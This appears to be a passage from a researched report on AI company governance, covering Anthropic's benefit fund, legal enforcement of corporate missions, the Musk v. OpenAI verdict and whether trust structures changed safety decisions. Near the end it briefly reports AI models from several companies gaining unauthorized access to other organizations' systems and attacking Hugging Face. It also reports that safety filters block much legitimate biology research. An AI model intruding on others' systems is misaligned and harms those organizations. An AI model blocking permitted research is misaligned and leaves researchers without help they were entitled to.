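If the company's value quadrupled from a baseline of $1 trillion, the fund would have up to $680 billion in stock under the first reading and $440 billion under the second. The first reading seems hard to sustain without a limit, since it would eventually give the fund more than half of the company. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, the method or any ceiling when it announced the plan. Both figures are upper limits because the board can decline to add shares at any step.

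### The founders' pledges and the claimed 20%

Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, not counting later additions to the fund. The total combines the fund's 5% with the co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their equity and a program that matches employees' donations.

The founders' part is probably the largest. The share counts for the seven founders in Financial Express add up to about 1.7 billion, so their pledge covers about 1.36 billion. They owned about 14% of Anthropic in August, and new share issues have since reduced that. If they now own between 10% and 14%, they have pledged 8% to 11% of the company. Adding the fund's 5% gives 13% to 16%, which leaves 4% to 7% for the employees' donations and the company's match of up to three to one.

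Anthropic's founders can withdraw their giving pledge, which the company's filing describes as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). That article valued the founders' stock at about $99 billion, using the last private share price. Four weeks later, just after the listing, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the pledge alone at $112 billion. The founders had not pledged a larger share of their stock in between, and a fall in the share price would reduce the figure just as quickly.

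The claimed 20% therefore adds together commitments of very different strength. Employees cannot take back shares they have already given to a charity, but the founders could still keep theirs, and Anthropic could take back what it puts into the fund.

### Stakes for the government

OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares, the Financial Times reported in July 2026. Under the proposal, other leading American AI companies would hand over stakes of the same size. The shares would go into a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*, Sam Altman had discussed the idea with President Trump, two cabinet members and Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to take a 50% stake in the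 big AI companies. It was unclear whether any other company would agree.

*OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the stake would have been worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. That is a one-time sum of about $125 for each American. On the day Anthropic announced its fund, Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX, worth about $150. Ray Madoff, the law professor who criticized Patagonia's tax treatment, told Marketplace that such a sum would do nothing for anybody. Stakes in several companies would be worth more in total, and all of them might grow, but Madoff's objection would still apply.

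The more serious objection is that the government also regulates these companies. A week before the report, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. A government with $42.6 billion in OpenAI stock would have a financial reason not to make such requests, and perhaps a reason to favor OpenAI over competitors in which it owned nothing. Giving the fund an equal stake in every large developer would reduce the favoritism, but the government would still want them all to grow. An analyst at the research firm Forrester warned that other countries might also demand stakes in exchange for access to their markets. Anthropic has instead suggested a "digital dividend", a tax on the AI industry that the government would pay out to Americans. This would give the public a share of the gains without making the government a shareholder, though tax revenue also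 rises when the industry grows.

### Who decides, and who can back out

| Arrangement | Who decides how to spend the money | Can someone revoke it? | Effect of issuing new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Whoever the contract names | Only as the contract allows | None, because the payment depends on the company's profit |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation's board, most of whom also sit on the company's board | No, because the Foundation owns the shares | Its percentage falls |
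| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, unless its governance terms provide otherwise | Apparently yes, because Anthropic owns the fund | Its percentage falls unless the board adds shares |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders, until they donate | Yes | The pledged percentage falls |
| Proposed government stakes | The government, or a fund it sets up | Depends on the terms | The percentage falls unless the terms prevent it |

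Dilution is a slower threat than revocation. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of its existing stock, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall to 23.6%. The stake would keep its value if buyers paid a fair price, because the company would have more cash. But the Foundation would get a smaller share of any later windfall, and an AI developer that needs ever more computing power may sell new shares many times.

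## Who can enforce a company's public mission?

A promise to the public is enforceable only if someone has both the right and a reason to sue over it. Shareholders can sue a company's directors, and attorneys general can sue a charity. Donors and the enforcers of purpose trusts have narrower rights, and members of the public have almost none. Elon Musk had more money and motive than nearly any other plaintiff would, yet he lost his case against OpenAI because he filed it too late.

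### Shareholders

Shareholders who together meet the ownership threshold can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) for failing to balance its purposes. A court could stop or reverse the directors' decision but would rarely award damages.

That makes such cases hard to finance. Lawyers for American shareholders usually work for a share of the money they recover. A suit that forced Alder Medicines to delay a profitable drug would recover no money, so the investors would have to pay the lawyers themselves, and their dividend would probably fall. A pension fund that worries about the whole economy might pay for such a suit, but most investors wouldn't.

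Shareholders also need evidence. Delaware lets the owner of a single share ask to inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct. Senate Bill 21 narrowed this right in March 2025. Shareholders can now usually get only formal documents, such as minutes, financial statements and the papers that went to the board. A court can order more if the company didn't keep proper minutes, or if the shareholder proves a compelling need.

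Suppose Alder's minutes record that the directors discussed patient safety for an hour before voting to launch the drug, but the chair told colleagues in an email that the discussion was for show. An investor could read the minutes but probably not the email. That email could decide the case, because directors meet the balancing duty mainly by informing themselves and acting without a conflict of interest.

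### Delaware's new rules for controlling shareholders

Senate Bill 21 also made it easier for a company to do business with a stockholder who controls it. Its definition of a controlling stockholder includes anyone who can elect directors who hold a majority of the board's votes, so OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both seem to qualify.

Suppose a charity controls Alder and wants to buy antibiotics from it at cost. Alder's other investors could object that the charity is taking value from them. Under earlier case law, the charity generally had to prove that the deal was fair unless both an independent committee of directors and the other shareholders had approved it. Now one of those approvals is normally enough, though a deal that takes a company private still needs both. According to Skadden (2026), the required approval protects against court orders as well as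 damages.

A controller who cares about the mission can therefore direct more of a company's resources to it with less fear of a lawsuit, but so can a founder who wants the resources for himself. The law also frees controlling shareholders from paying damages for carelessness, which lowers the risk for trustees who elect a disastrous board. But a claim that directors neglected the mission often involves no deal with the controller, and then the limits on access to company records will matter more.

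The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the rules on controlling shareholders on February 27, 2026. Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, had challenged the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, as Mondaq reports. He argued that the law unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery and wiped out shareholders' existing claims. The justices rejected both arguments, according to Reed Smith. The law therefore applies to older transactions, unless a case about them was pending or finished by February 17, 2025.

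*Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) connects the decision to Delaware's efforts to keep companies from moving to other states. The decision settled whether the rules were constitutional, but not how judges will apply them to a controller whose purpose is not its own profit.

### How Pennsylvania stopped the sale of Hershey

Attorneys general represent the public in cases about charities. They can ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove a charity's directors. This gives them a great deal of influence over OpenAI, because a charity controls it. They have no comparable role at Anthropic, whose trust is not a charity.

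Pennsylvania's attorney general used this power against the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey. The company's founder, Milton Hershey, had left his shares in trust for a school for poor children. By 2002 the trust owned about 31% of Hershey Foods and had 77% of the votes, and the stock made up more than half of the trust's assets. That July, news emerged that the trustees wanted to sell the company and spread the money across other investments.

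That is ordinary advice for a charity, and the trustees said the attorney general's office had encouraged them to diversify. But the town of Hershey depended on the company, and its residents protested. The attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, went to court, arguing that a sale could harm the community. In September a judge temporarily barred the trustees from selling. They then voted 10 to 7 to reject a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. An appeals court upheld the judge's order that month.

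Blocking the sale probably cost the school's pupils money. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated from share price movements that it cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Their estimate doesn't count the jobs a buyer might have cut, and Milton Hershey built the town as well as the school. Still, the trust existed to educate children, and Fisher gave great weight to workers and neighbors who could vote. Pennsylvania soon changed its law to require such trustees to consider how a sale would affect the local community.

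The case shows how quickly an attorney general can stop a multibillion-dollar sale. It also shows that the "public" he protects may be mostly local. OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, but only Californians elect California's attorney general.

Attorneys general can also do too little, and nobody can easily force them to sue. They have many charities to supervise and limited staff, and a case against a popular local employer can lose them votes.

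### What binds OpenAI to its promises

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has an advantage in enforcement over anyone who relies on OpenAI's public statements, because the company signed a contract with his office. The October 2025 memorandum names the court that would hear a dispute and lets the state review material transactions. Bonta would have to prove only that OpenAI broke the agreement, and a judge could then order it to comply.

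Some promises would be much easier to enforce than others. A court could easily determine whether OpenAI gave the required notice of a change to its foundation's rights. To enforce the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions, Bonta would need evidence of their reasons, which would be hard to get because directors who put money first rarely say so in writing.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has no similar contract. If OpenAI broke its commitments, she would presumably rely on her general powers over charities.

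### How Musk obtained the right to sue

Donors usually have a weak claim once a charity has their money. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* explains that donors' lawsuits normally involve a written gift agreement, which courts don't always treat as a binding contract. Some donors cannot sue at all. The group, which speaks for donors, has proposed a model law to change that.

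Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and sued it in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose and the recipient has to use it for that purpose. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one. Musk said he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He relied mostly on emails and conversations rather than a gift agreement. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came with no conditions.

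The evidence supported parts of both accounts. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk threatened in September 2017 to stop funding OpenAI unless the other founders committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November, Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". But Musk himself proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". In August 2018, Altman sent Musk draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary, and Musk did not reply.

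Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland first had to decide whether a donor could bring the case. Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's supreme court let people with a "special interest" in a trust sue too, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at the University of California, Los Angeles. An influential summary of American trust law once said that the creator of a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it. The current edition says the creator can, and Gonzalez Rogers followed it in January 2026.

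OpenAI also argued that a California statute on standing did not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. The judge disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets and done most of its work in California. OpenAI further objected that Musk had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own a donor's money before passing it on to charities. The judge replied that Musk had told the funds where to send the money and they had sent it. She wrote that a large number of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce if using an intermediary removed the right to sue.

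Her ruling could help other donors, but she is a trial judge, and other judges don't have to follow her reading of California law. Most donors also have less reason to sue than Musk did. He owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, which may be true. Any money he won would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit, so a donor without a competing business would have had little reason to spend years and a fortune on the case.

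### The trial and the verdict

Musk had tried to stop OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it in March 2025 because it was "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Fortune (2025) reports that she indicated she would have been inclined to block the restructuring if Musk's donations had clearly created a trust.

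Just before the trial began in April 2026, Musk dropped his fraud claims to simplify the case. He kept his claims that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and been unjustly enriched, meaning that they had unfairly kept benefits obtained at his expense. In a related claim, he accused Microsoft of knowingly helping them.

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. Because a judge decides claims like these, the nine jurors only advised.

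Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the jurors heard 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit subsidiary. Coates said it had created value in the range of $200 billion for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

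On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding that day, saying substantial evidence supported it, and adopted it in a written order on May 20. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off date for each of the three claims. The dates fit California's time limits for suing, counted back from when Musk sued.

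| Claim | Cut-off date | What nobody decided |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 2021 | Whether Musk's gifts created a trust, and whether OpenAI broke its terms |
| Unjust enrichment | August 2022 | Whether OpenAI, Altman and Brockman unfairly kept a benefit |
| Microsoft's assistance | November 2021 | Whether Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach |

According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the jurors were to skip the other questions on the verdict form if they found that the claims were brought too late. So the court never decided whether OpenAI could lawfully move "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property, and all its employees, into a for-profit company, or what the remedy for a breach would be. The judge was holding a hearing on remedies when the jury returned.

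Musk called the result a "calendar technicality", and he is right that he did not lose on the merits. The time limit makes it hard for any donor to decide when to sue a charity that changes gradually, because a donor who sues at the first step may have little harm to show and may miss the deadline by waiting for clear evidence. OpenAI moved away from its original structure in steps from 2019 on, and Musk argued that he couldn't have known the full extent of the change until 2023.

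California generally gives its attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets. The verdict against Musk does not bind Bonta, though he is unlikely to challenge a restructuring he helped negotiate.

### Has Musk appealed?

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but had not filed a notice of appeal as of August 2026. A party normally cannot appeal until the whole case ends, and other parts of the lawsuit, including Musk and xAI's competition claims and OpenAI's counterclaims, were still before Gonzalez Rogers. On May 19 Musk asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, but she had not granted it by August.

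xAI's reported appeal to the Ninth Circuit in July is part of a different lawsuit, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)).

If Musk appeals, the jury's quick, unanimous verdict may carry less weight than it seems to. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, says in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision. A successful appeal would probably first revive the claims for further proceedings, without establishing that OpenAI had broken a trust.

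The parties might also settle. In July Gonzalez Rogers appointed a former federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate. He is to mediate every claim without a final judgment, according to MLex (2026), so a settlement could leave the charitable trust question permanently unanswered.

### Enforcers of purpose trusts

The enforcer of a purpose trust does not have to prove a special interest, because the trust document or a court gives them the right to sue. A judge could order the trustees to follow the document, make them repay losses or replace them. The enforcer's claim is against the trustees, not the company. If Alder's directors ignored its mission, the enforcer could sue the trustees for failing to act, but could not normally sue the directors over their business decisions.

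Even an enforcer willing to sue may need the trustees' cooperation to learn what is happening. A trust document could help by giving the enforcer a budget, a right to information and a term the trustees cannot cut short.

Anthropic and some of its long-term shareholders can enforce the trust agreement if trustees exceed their powers or neglect their duties. But they have less reason to complain about trustees who are too friendly to the company, which is the failure the public has most reason to fear.

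### The public

People harmed by a company usually cannot sue it merely for breaking its promise to benefit them, though they can still sue under ordinary laws on pollution, fraud or dangerous products. Judges worry that if anyone could sue, charities would spend their money fighting lawsuits, a concern the California Supreme Court raised in its 1964 decision.

Public pressure may still influence an official who has standing. Campaigners urged both attorneys general to intervene before OpenAI changed its restructuring plan. California also lets its attorney general authorize a private person to bring a case about a charity, so a citizen who thinks the attorney general is too close to a company may have to ask him for permission to sue it.

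## Have these structures changed what AI companies decide?

Courts rarely enforce a company's public mission, so its legal structure has to work mostly by changing decisions inside the company. According to testimony, this has happened at OpenAI, where the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) twice formally asked the company to delay a model. At Anthropic, nobody has publicly identified a costly decision caused by the trust or by the company's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Anthropic has made costly decisions for safety, but its founders' views explain them at least as well as its legal structure does.

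### Separating the structure from the founders

A structure has clearly mattered if it led a company to make a costly decision that its leaders would not otherwise have made, and that an ordinary company would probably not have made. Suppose the chief executive of Alder Medicines delays the new drug because its side effect worries her, and the trustee approves. The delay is then due to her, not the trust. If she wants to launch the drug and the trustee's three directors outvote her, the trust caused the delay. The trust also caused it if she never proposed the launch because she expected to lose the vote, but outsiders would see no sign of that.

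It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's trust has changed the company's decisions, because people who worry about AI are also the most likely to set up a trust to restrain an AI company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 with their own ideas about safety, and they have pledged most of their equity to charity. When they and the trustees want the same thing, no one can tell from the decision whether the trust affected it.

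In the summer of 2022, before its trust existed, Anthropic had just trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei was cautious without a trust, which weakens the case for crediting the trust with similar decisions later.

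### The limited release of Mythos

By February 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. It announced the model in early April but gave access only to selected organizations, so they could fix their systems before criminals had similar tools. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the program began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and later invited about 150 more, such as power, water and telecom companies. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that the public release came on June 9.

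Amodei has said that a general release of Mythos would have been "much more economically rational" and that Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But the delay also had commercial benefits. In April, when Anthropic was valued at around $380 billion, Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the delay could pay off in the long run. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, with Mythos still restricted. The restriction clearly didn't deter them, though they might have paid even more after a general release.

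An ordinary company might also have held Mythos back. A developer whose model helped criminals shut down a power grid would face lawsuits, angry customers and new regulation. The business judgment rule would easily protect directors who delayed a release to avoid those consequences.

The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. That is evidence that executives consulted them, but it would mean much more if the executives had wanted a wide release. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that the trust also did not yet have its board majority, which Anthropic announced on April 14. The decision therefore fails the test on current evidence, though minutes or emails showing that the trustees changed someone's mind could change that.

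### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum, with a $200 million contract at stake, according to *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai. Anthropic kept its limits, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defense work.

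The contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. The designation was a much greater threat because it could also drive away companies that work for the military. Amodei says the dispute could have seriously damaged Anthropic's future. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

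The refusal is a better candidate than Mythos for a decision that the company's structure changed, because many ordinary companies would have given way. Yet Amodei defended it himself, and there is no public evidence that the trustees were responsible for it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says only that PBC status "arguably" came to the forefront in the dispute. That status let directors openly weigh the interests of people the government might watch, but directors of an ordinary company could have justified the same decision by arguing that customers and researchers would leave if it abandoned its principles.

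OpenAI's behavior also suggests that a mission structure doesn't settle such questions. It signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to reveal whether its Safety and Security Committee reviewed the terms. The two companies may have negotiated different protections, so the contract doesn't prove that OpenAI cared less about the risks.

*The Filing* argues that the Pentagon captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could. That seems wrong about the military limits, which Anthropic kept. But the post identifies a real gap in the design. The trust protects Anthropic's board from investors who want to replace it, but it has no comparable way to protect the company from a government that can damage its business.

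### Weaker promises at Anthropic

In the month of the ultimatum, Anthropic removed a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, made in the 2023 version, to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the third version abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop, even if other companies did not, when Anthropic could not give enough assurance about the risks. He also criticized a separate "frontier compliance framework" as weaker than the scaling policy. The framework has no binding rules for models that Anthropic uses internally.

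Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He also defended the strategy behind them, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to show competitors that careful development is possible, and he thinks it has far more influence when its models are among the best. A company that stopped alone would lose that influence. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as expressing the same view, with Anthropic slowing down only if the rest of the industry does too.

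The argument is reasonable, but it could justify dropping almost any burdensome promise, since every such promise helps competitors catch up. A trust that elects directors is useful partly because it can ask whether the company is making an exception for good reasons or just because the promise has become inconvenient. The board had to consult the trustees before changing the policy, but their advice is not public, so it is unclear whether they opposed the change or agreed with Amodei.

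In his reply to Calvin, Amodei also listed safety measures that cost Anthropic business. The company refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries. Its filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate research that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists. The list shows that Anthropic hasn't simply maximized profit, but Amodei attributed these measures to the company's strategy and convictions and didn't credit the trust.

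### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California law, SB 53, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework.

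| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI research | OpenAI stops further development | No equivalent promise |
| Outside experts | They help evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The company's Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | No equivalent role |
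| Models used inside the company | Covered | Largely left out |

The older framework remains in effect, so OpenAI can say that it added a document for regulators and withdrew nothing. But only a breach of the newer, weaker framework exposes it to penalties under SB 53, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives every developer a reason to promise less in the document that a regulator enforces and to put its more ambitious commitments elsewhere, and OpenAI's mission structure did not prevent it from doing so.

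OpenAI also let the Preparedness Framework go out of date. It had promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by September 2026 it had not revised it for 17 months. The framework said OpenAI would add safeguards for critical capabilities before any model reached them. OpenAI then classified its Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities without having added those safeguards. On August 18 the company said it would update the framework. In November it began to require a review before researchers pass a model to other staff, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The SSC may have demanded some of these changes, but it either missed the original problem or tolerated it.

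### The staff who resigned

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

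These departures are evidence against the structures because the people who left knew more than outsiders do about how the companies make decisions. But the departures don't measure how safe the companies are compared with others. A company that recruits people by promising to protect humanity will lose more of them over a broken promise than a company that never made the promise, so resignations could be more common at the more careful company.

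### Google, Meta and Microsoft

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%.

The largest differences concern who in the company is responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median was zero, and OpenAI, Google and Meta apparently all scored zero, although only OpenAI had a controlling nonprofit. This suggests that mission structures do not reliably produce better internal oversight.

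Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promised rather than what they did. They also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and Anthropic has since weakened its policy further. Accident records don't show the mission-driven companies doing better. Not For Private Gain reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

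Even consistent ratings would prove little with so few companies. Suppose a rating covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places. There are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so this would happen one time in ten if the ranking were random. The companies also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of a mission structure. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies depend on AI for nearly all their revenue, while the other three have large older businesses to protect. The comparison could still disprove a claim that every mission structure produces good safety practices.

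Comparing a single company before and after its structure changed would remove some of these differences. But Anthropic's trust gained power while the company grew from a small laboratory into one of the world's largest businesses, and that growth could easily have changed its behavior more than the trust did.

### Why the pull toward profit may persist

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social commitments over time. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder may dislike the plan but knows that her shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and start polluting before it comes.

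*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic used mission boards and special shares to guard against investors when the greater threat came from employees and suppliers. Young AI companies lack the cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so they pay partly in equity. This turns employees and suppliers into "superstakeholders", who want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees paid only a salary have reason to prefer a stable employer, but those with valuable stock gain more if a risky bet succeeds. OpenAI's staff could sell their stock at prices that valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in early 2024. The employee revolt that reversed Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 fits the argument well.

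*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) argues that directors have little incentive to help other groups at shareholders' expense, even if they are allowed to. Trustees with no financial stake in the company are meant to correct that. Tallarita, of Harvard Law School, discussed Anthropic's trustees on the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), which also considered what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

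Anthropic's suppliers put more pressure on it now than when the Harvard chapter appeared. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026. Anthropic owes about half of the $450 billion to Google and Amazon, which gives them leverage over it even though their shares carry no votes. At the average rate, a three-month halt to its business would leave it with $11 billion to $16 billion in bills. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, enough to survive such a halt, but the contracts make every delay more expensive.

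Investors can also apply pressure by offering a low price for a company's shares. Jesse Fried, who co-wrote *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure spoiled its stock-market listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify its 2025 agreement with them.

The drift argument explains less about Anthropic's behavior in 2026. Employees with valuable stock are not known to have demanded a settlement with the Pentagon or a faster release of Mythos. Anthropic also kept supporting limits on chip exports to China, although Amodei says this caused problems with partners the company is "very dependent" on. A determined management can resist this pressure, at least while money is easy to raise.

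The Harvard chapter suggests paying staff partly in shares whose number depends on meeting safety goals. Such awards usually run for three years, but some dangers might take longer to appear. The chapter recommends that an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's trust, judge whether the company has met the goals. Another proposal is cheap debt that turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. This would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed for the change, though few investors may want to buy such debt.

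### Deterrence and attraction

Defenders of mission structures can reply that overseers in the best ones rarely have to use their powers. Most of Novo Nordisk's directors left in 2025 before its foundation could vote them out, and the SSC's chair said that nobody at OpenAI had resisted its requests. Similarly, Anthropic's executives may drop a reckless plan because the trustees could replace the directors who approved it.

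The reply is plausible, but for several months the threat at Anthropic was weaker than it should have been. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in October 2026, and the chief executive could break a tie. Amodei and the two other directors the trust had not elected could therefore have prevailed over the trust's three. The trustees could have regained their majority by filling the seat, but leaving it open for months gave executives less reason to worry about them.

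Deterrence should also leave some evidence, even if nobody casts a hostile vote. Executives would ask the trustees' opinion early, prepare safer alternatives before meeting them and sometimes withdraw a proposal. Anthropic could publish a few such cases without revealing trade secrets. Until it or a former insider does, outsiders cannot tell whether the trust deters bad decisions or does nothing.

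A structure might also work by attracting careful people. If so, the test at the start of this section is too strict, because under it a cautious decision counts as the result of an employee's views even if she joined only because of the trust. One visible example is Paul Christiano, whose seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation met a requirement of the company's agreement with California.

But attracting people who believe in the mission is not a dependable substitute for control. OpenAI's nonprofit also attracted such people, and nearly all of them sided with Altman against its board in 2023. According to the Harvard chapter, researchers who doubt the dangers can work elsewhere, perhaps for more money and under fewer rules. A trust may therefore draw more careful staff to one company and leave its competitors with less careful staff.
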